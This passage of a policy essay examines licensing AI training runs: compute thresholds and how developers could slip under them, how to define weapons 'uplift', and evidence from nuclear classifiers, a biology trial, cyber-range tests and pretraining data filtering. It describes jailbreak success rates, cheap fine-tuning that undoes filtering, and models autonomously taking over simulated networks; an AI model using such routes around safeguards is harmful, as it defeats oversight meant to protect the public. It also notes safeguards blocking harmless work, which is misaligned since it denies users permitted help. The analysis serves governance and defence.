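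The conversion puts the memo's line about six times above the European one and somewhat below the 10^26 common in American laws and bills.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Line or model |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | Line for models trained mainly on biological sequences, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
| 2 × 10^24 | Evo 2, a model of DNA |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| 6 × 10^25 | The memo's line, converted at 16 bits |
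| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (general line), California's SB 53, FRONTIER Act |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | The example of one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens |

Bit operations are an awkward unit for a licence threshold because the count depends on numerical precision. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits, yet the 32-bit run would use twice as many bit operations. The Commission avoids this problem by counting every operation equally, regardless of precision.

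The memo's hardware threshold is much lower than its training threshold. A company with exactly 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of top speed, would need about five years to reach 6 × 10^25 operations. The hardware licence would therefore cover many owners who could not realistically carry out a training run large enough to need a licence.

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), about 20 known models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and none with more than 10^26. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 because the lower one would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their advice concerned evaluation and reporting duties. The case for exempting ordinary models is stronger for licensing, which can delay a training run for months.

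### Runs that are hard to count

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, the model attempts many problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than adjusting the weights. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, Erben and colleagues put the search for each move at 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move at 10^11 FLOP. A developer that counted only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes reinforcement learning in its total. A licence should also include it, and should treat the planned total as a ceiling, so that a developer who later wants a longer run has to apply again.

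Even a full count of a model's training computation can be a misleading guide to its capability. In a 2025 article cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing behind AI models, concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, a licensing threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the pattern, so this may have been a brief exception.

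Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that it and similar techniques can cut the computation needed for a given ability by up to about ten times. They worried that a company might train a teacher above the computation threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. A training licence would largely prevent this, because the teacher would need a licence even if the company never released it.

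A different company could still train a student model on a licensed model's answers. The Commission's method counts the computation used to generate private training data, including answers the developer throws away, but not the computation used to train the teacher, the model that supplies the answers. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed either covering every student whose teacher was above the compute threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for such runs. Both rules could work before training begins, provided the developer discloses that it is using a teacher.

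A developer might also split one large run into smaller ones, a weakness acknowledged in the memo. The obvious remedy is to add up all the computation behind a set of weights and require a licence before the step that would take the total over the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 did not do this consistently. Pistillo and Villalobos read it as counting later fine-tuning only if the original model was already over 10^26 operations. A developer could then have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and continued with another 9 × 10^25 without being covered by the bill.

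Training computation is harder to count when a developer merges several models. Erben and colleagues considered a case where ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, are combined into one. They preferred to count only the largest, since combining models does not necessarily add new abilities, but conceded that developers might use this rule to hide computation. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to train all the combined weights. That seems the safer choice for a licence, because officials can waive a requirement for a harmless merger but can't refuse a run that the law doesn't cover.

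Fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model is the hardest case for any computing threshold. It typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website, too many for any agency to license individually. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's guidelines give a company that modifies a model the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15%, which they calculated as roughly the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's general ability to predict text.

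Weapons help is a narrow skill, though, and small amounts of training can greatly improve such skills. Erben and colleagues describe a model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much computation as its original training. Neither percentage threshold would catch a similar gain in a dangerous subject. The practical time to deal with fine-tuning is before the original developer publishes the weights, and a licensing official could ask, before the run begins, whether the developer plans to publish them.

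Specialised models can fall far below every general compute threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the American threshold. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a similar objection about military AI, noting that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. That example does little to weaken the memo's proposal, which doesn't cover targeting systems. Biological models are a stronger objection because bioweapons are among the harms the licence is meant to prevent.

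Finally, a model can become more capable after training if its user devotes more computation to each request, for example by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best. The computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the existing thresholds don't account for this. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26.

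The expense makes this a poor way to serve millions of customers, but expense would matter less to someone with one valuable question about a pathogen. A training licence cannot control such use directly, but it can require the developer to test the model with ample computing power, so that the tests do not underestimate what a determined user could get from it.

### How better methods wear down a fixed line

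Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 after log 10 / log *g* years. That is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and about 1.3 years if *g* is 6. Training a model with that ability would then fall well below a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given quality of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the gain had reached about 4 times a year. The Epoch AI estimate covers only pre-training, so 6 times a year is plausible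 if better post-training adds to the gains.

Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and risk changes quickly. Erben and colleagues reply that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save money. Training computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A fixed threshold would therefore continue to cover the leading models, along with a growing number of others.

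The disagreement is partly about what the compute threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as the frontier advances. A licence meant to stop models from helping with bioweapons has to cover models that reach a certain level of ability, which means lowering the threshold unless society's defences improve. A lower threshold covers more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos count fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 that had trained one above 10^24. An agency could have managed either number then, but each further reduction would cover smaller companies and universities with less capacity to prepare an application.

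### Alternatives to a fixed computing line

A threshold based on capability would address the danger more directly than one based on computing power. Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponisation by what a system can do and how people intend to use it, with regularly updated tests. Before training, however, a model's capabilities can only be forecast. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have adjusted automatically as training methods improved, but a developer could have avoided it by predicting that its model would perform poorly. It would be useful as a second trigger alongside a computing threshold, which is harder to dispute.

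Officials can check a company's revenue or research spending before a run begins. The FRONTIER Act's larger duties apply only to companies with both $50 million or more in revenue and $1 billion or more in AI spending over three years. This spares small firms, but it would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing. Spending alone would be a better test of who can afford a dangerous run, but it would not identify which of a large company's runs needed a licence.

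A separate threshold for biological data could also be applied before training, because the developer chooses the data. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 would have covered Evo 2, which used about twenty times the computation needed to reach it. But it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could mix the same sequences into a larger body of ordinary text and be subject to the general threshold instead. Counting the computation spent on biological sequences, whatever else was in the data, would close this gap. The memo recommends addressing such specialised data in a separate effort from its computing licences.

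Finally, the law could let a regulator change the compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it, and Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year. A changing threshold can work for licences issued before training if the law specifies which date's threshold applies, such as the date the developer reserves its chips.

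The EU can change its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware. The FRONTIER Act requires its Under Secretary to consider the same developments, with a review at least every two years, but allows only increases. If efficiency improved by a factor of 3 each year, training a model to a given ability would take 1/9 of the compute after two years. If it improved by a factor of 6, it would take 1/36. A regulator that could only raise the threshold could reduce the number of licences, but could not bring models that had fallen below the threshold back under licensing.

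## What counts as help with nuclear, biological and cyber weapons

When a planned training run is large enough to need a licence, an official has to judge whether the resulting model would help somebody build a weapon. "Help" could mean four things. A licence could forbid the model from producing certain text, holding certain knowledge in its weights, having a certain ability, or giving uplift, meaning that people achieve more with the model than with the other means available to them. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

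### Text, knowledge, ability and uplift

Suppose a company trains its model never to reveal the ending of a famous detective novel. The model refuses every request, so it passes a test that checks only its output. But the ending is still in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them could probably recover it by fine-tuning. A model that was never trained on the novel doesn't have the ending in its weights, but it will still reveal the ending if a user pastes in the last chapter and asks for a summary.

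A language model may recite the rules of chess perfectly and still make illegal moves halfway through a game. A program trained only on records of games could play well without being able to state a single rule, so deleting every chess manual from the training data would not guarantee a model that can't play chess.

A model's ability to do a task does not always give its user uplift. A model may multiply twelve-digit numbers without error, but someone who owns a calculator gains nothing from that ability. A translation model that cannot answer questions about boilers can still give a lot of uplift to an engineer who cannot read a Japanese repair manual.

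Uplift is the closest of the four to the harm, and the hardest to measure. Researchers give the same task to two groups chosen at random, only one of which has the model. If a share *p*₁ succeeds with the model and a share *p*₀ without it, uplift is either the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. The two can rank tasks in opposite orders. If 40% of beginners bake a decent loaf with a cookbook, and 60% with a cookbook and a model, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. For a harder recipe, the shares might be 1% and 3%, a difference of two points but a ratio of 3.

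Legislators would have to choose between these measures. The ratio shows how much the model multiplies an existing risk. The difference, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the number of extra successes. Nobody knows how many people would try to build these weapons, and a helpful model might raise that number by making the project look feasible.

The statute would also have to specify what the group without the model may use. If they may use every AI model already on the market, a developer can always argue that its new model adds little to what competitors offer. A regulator who kept accepting this argument could license a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Limiting the group to tools that were available on a fixed date avoids this problem. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities,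 compared a model's biological help with the tools available in 2021.

Of the four, developers can control knowledge most directly before training, because they choose which documents the model is trained on.

### Nuclear secrets and a standard the developer may not see

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three subjects to define because American law already defines them. The 2023 memo's nuclear clause relies on the legal category of Restricted Data, which covers atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*) requires officials to declassify data that they judge publishable "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

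Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this rule to the Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified". The rules in *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* apply to anyone who might generate Restricted Data, so a company could in principle create a state secret without having seen classified information.

According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, the government has tested its power to suppress such material in court only once, and the result was inconclusive. In 1979 it obtained an order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

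The classification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defined a document to include any product that "contains or reveals information, regardless of its physical form". On a literal reading, a model's weights could be a classified document if the model reliably produced Restricted Data, though a court might not accept that reading. A licence that mentioned only Restricted Data would not cover Formerly Restricted Data, a separate category in the same rules that is still classified despite its name and mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons.

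The law gives officials a precise standard, but most developers aren't allowed to read it, and an official who confirmed that a model's answer was right would be revealing the secret. So people with security clearances have to do the testing and report results that reveal little.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked in this way since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In October of that year President Biden asked the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

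NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's security classification low enough to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI program that labels conversations as they happen. To protect its users' data, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the labels matched its own judgement. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

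Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if the test used roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. That would be a serious problem in practice, because so few conversations concern nuclear weapons that false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones.

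The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it can still be hard to tell from a chat whether someone is a legitimate researcher or is trying to build a bomb.

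The classifier, like any output filter, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it would not satisfy a licence condition about what a model learns. But a regulator could reuse the arrangement behind it. The NNSA could give developers a similar list for screening documents before training, and its cleared staff could test checkpoints during the run. A developer whose model failed might never learn exactly why, which would make it hard to appeal.

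### Biology, where much of the knowledge is public

Biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data. Researchers publish most of their work, and much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both medicine and weapons. A legislator would have to write the list of dangerous subjects from scratch, and a detailed public list might point people towards them.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or noticing that cells look unhealthy. A model could give a beginner every published method and still fail to make them a competent technician.

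*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type that researchers commonly use in gene therapy.

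Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to a group with internet access but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

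Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

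If a licence forbade any model that doubled a beginner's chance of success, the trial could not show whether the 2025 models broke that rule, because both intervals include 2. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and had recruited enough volunteers to detect that difference, but far fewer people finished. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. An agency could hardly run such an experiment for every new model, and the developer would probably have a better model by the time the results arrived.

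The volunteers' records help explain why the models did not help more. The AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on the DNA assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to spot them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

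Developers' reports on newer models give more cause for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, Sol. Both models reach the company's High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. The next threshold, Critical, meant that a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

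The trial and the system card can both be right because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measured how much mid-2025 models helped beginners. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes evaluations of the newer model's own ability, none of which required anyone to keep a real sample sterile. In one, the model predicted the results of 21 experiments that academics had not yet published. In another, it developed new methods for computational biology. A third tested how much of a simulated laboratory project it could carry out with three harmless organisms.

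The models have also changed, and one that made fewer mistakes with DNA would remove an obstacle that held back the volunteers in 2025. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A company also has reason to set its threshold cautiously, because reaching it triggers extra safeguards. The evidence therefore supports concern about the 2026 models but does not show how much they would help a beginner in a laboratory.

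A model's refusals can reveal little about its biological ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several versions that shared the same checkpoint but had different safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, though without a distinct jump over earlier models. With OpenAI's separate classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests related to evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The assessment took less than three weeks, and nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that the model lost any biological ability during that time.

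### Cyber skill grows out of programming skill

A developer can withhold much less from a model in software security. Programmers who repair flaws and attackers who exploit them both start by reading code and working out what its author overlooked. Deleting articles about hacking from the training data might slow a model's progress, but the model would still have the programming skill that developers want and customers pay for.

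AI models' cyber and general software skills have improved at similar rates. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks in general, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) also reported large gains in coding and cybersecurity together. Similar growth does not prove that improving one skill improves the other, since developers might be training both.

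Better evidence comes from zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found and used two of them in one of OpenAI's evaluations. If nobody had written about these flaws, the training data contained no description of them for a filter to remove.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, though the network was weakly defended and contained a planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a harder range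 with stronger security and no planted route.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
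| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy results suggest that the models did more than recall known attacks. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the organisation had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer (quoted in Fakti.bg, *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*).

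The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the network had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than intended, though without passwords (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. AISI nonetheless called it "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Better tools or a larger budget might well improve the models' performance.

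AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But when a model can do most of an attack alone, its user needs less skill, so the difference between what the model can do and how much it helps the user shrinks. Someone without the skill to break into a network might be able to pay for an attempt. They would still have to gain initial access to the network, avoid its defenders and get past the model developer's safeguards.

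A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at this level. Experts had watched it turn unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

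Outside tests support a large improvement. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. GPT-6.2 Astra also failed the 15 hardest challenges, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These failures are compatible with the designation, since OpenAI's definition refers to "many" protected systems.

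Earlier in the year, sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what its Mythos models could do (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. A government institute ran the Zero Energy tests, so the results make it harder to dismiss claims like Anthropic's as marketing, even though they concern another company's models.

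### What a licence could ask about cyber skill

Forbidding cyber ability altogether would come close to forbidding models that are good at programming. A licence could instead require a developer to disclose the reinforcement learning environments it plans to use. An environment is a set of practice problems with automatic scoring, and some might reward a model for breaking into a system. The developer can list its environments before the run starts, and an official could ask why each one is necessary or make the licence conditional on leaving some out.

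Disclosure would show where a developer was deliberately training attack skill, but not how much skill the model was gaining from ordinary programming problems. A developer could also describe an attack exercise as training for defenders, often truthfully. Tests at checkpoints would still be necessary, because a model's skill can change between them. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier one.

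The licence could also restrict access after training. OpenAI did this voluntarily with GPT-6 Astra, giving a small group of testers its advanced cyber functions before extending them to more defenders. It also trained the model to refuse more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitors accounts.

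Restrictions also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI tightened its limits further for GPT-6.2. According to Infobae, the company acknowledged that both versions were less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security tasks.

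Restricting access probably gives defenders months rather than years. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber abilities, and in July 2026 it reported that the gap had narrowed. According to Fakti.bg, the institute thinks open-weight models could match the Zero Energy results in 2027. Defenders could use the delay to repair their software if they get access to the restricted models early enough.

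### Ranking the three subjects

Dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from general ability in the nuclear field than in biology or cybersecurity. The law already defines that knowledge, and a model can explain reactors, medical isotopes and arms treaties without containing a weapon design. The separation is imperfect because a model that is good at physics might infer classified facts from public ones. But anyone trying to build a bomb would still need special nuclear material, which is scarce and closely guarded.

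The most worrying work in biology belongs to recognisable parts of fields such as virology, so a developer could leave much of it out of the training data and still produce a model that writes code, translates and answers everyday medical questions. However, the model would be less useful to scientists who study vaccines, and there is no agreed list of what to remove. Withholding documents might achieve the most in biology, because the relevant papers are public and would otherwise enter the training data.

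A developer can train a model without showing it known cyberattacks or giving it practice in carrying them out, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them will probably also learn to break them. For cyber weapons, the training licence would therefore have to rely mainly on disclosure, tests during the run and limits on who can use the finished model.

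## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering means removing selected documents before training. It fits the 2023 memo's demand for "appropriate methods" better than most techniques because a developer can describe the filter, and an official can judge the description, before the run begins. Unlike refusals and output filters, it also changes what the model knows. Its value depends on how accurately the filter sorts documents, how easily someone can later teach the model the missing material, and whether the model needs to have read that material at all.

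### How a filter sorts documents

A large training set has too many documents for people to read, so developers sort them automatically, usually in stages. The first stage is a simple screen that takes little computing power, such as a program that searches every document for a list of technical terms. Documents with few or none of these terms go straight into the training data. Most documents pass at this stage, which keeps the cost of sorting down.

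The second stage is a classifier that the developer trained on examples labelled hazardous or harmless. It scores only the documents that the screen flagged. This stage is useful because a word like "pathogen" appears in hospital leaflets as well as in weapons research.

The developer then chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. To keep the training set the same size, the developer can replace the removed documents with others. A model that gets cooking pages in place of biology papers will probably be worse at biology in general, but the developer can avoid some of this loss by using biology papers that the classifier cleared.

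Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. It removes 9,500 hazardous documents and leaves 500, but it also discards 99,900 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the discarded documents are harmless, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all documents correctly, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones 999 to 1. With a higher threshold for removal, the filter might catch only 80% of the hazardous documents and wrongly remove 0.1% of the rest. The developer would then lose 9,990 harmless documents but leave 2,000 hazardous ones in the data.

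Whether the 500 leftover documents matter depends partly on how often they repeat the same facts. If a dangerous fact appears in 40 hazardous documents, and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, two copies will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 13%. A model may not learn much from two copies among 10 million documents. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier trained on scientific papers might miss the same fact every time it appears in a lecture transcript or an exam question.

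### Models that never read the papers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest public test of filtering. The team, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. All were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the amount of training could not explain any difference between them.

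The researchers used knowledge related to biological threats, but harmless in itself, as a proxy for real weapons information. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. They used an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects as examples of what to remove.

For the first stage, they had a language model extract technical terms from these papers and flagged any document containing two or more of the terms. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pre-training. For the second stage, they trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. To help it recognise the subject outside scientific papers, they included versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the training computation and took about a day and a half on 80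 Nvidia H100 chips.

A model can beat random guessing on the standard WMDP-Bio test without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

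| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They scored well above chance on the multiple-choice test, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions. No version of the filter clearly reduced the models' general ability.

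O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the withheld papers. This was a test of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore an ability that a developer removed or suppressed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pre-training.

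This is a large improvement on a weak starting point. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the number used in the model's original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

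They expected the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. This argument is convincing for secret or scattered information but weaker for published biology, where an attacker with some training may already know which papers to collect. In that case, filtering would stop a casual user of a stolen model but only delay a competent one.

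A second weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, even without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of papers about biological threats, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary. Modifying the model's weights after training could block this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

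The team also tried to teach the models false biology, hoping that this would interfere with later attempts to teach them the truth. The training brought no convincing benefit, and in some cases the filtered models scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards. The researchers suspected that the false documents had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering seems to work better on precise facts than on tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model can learn a laboratory technique only from particular documents, but may be rude or comply with a harmful request whichever documents it was trained on. If so, filtering is more promising for the weapons clauses of a training licence than for the clause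 on escape, which concerns a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared several ways of recognising harmful documents, from simple lists of names to large language models that followed written rules. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

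At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, the filter reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology.

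The result is encouraging but small. The unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise answer most of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues called the models medium-sized without giving a figure, and left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

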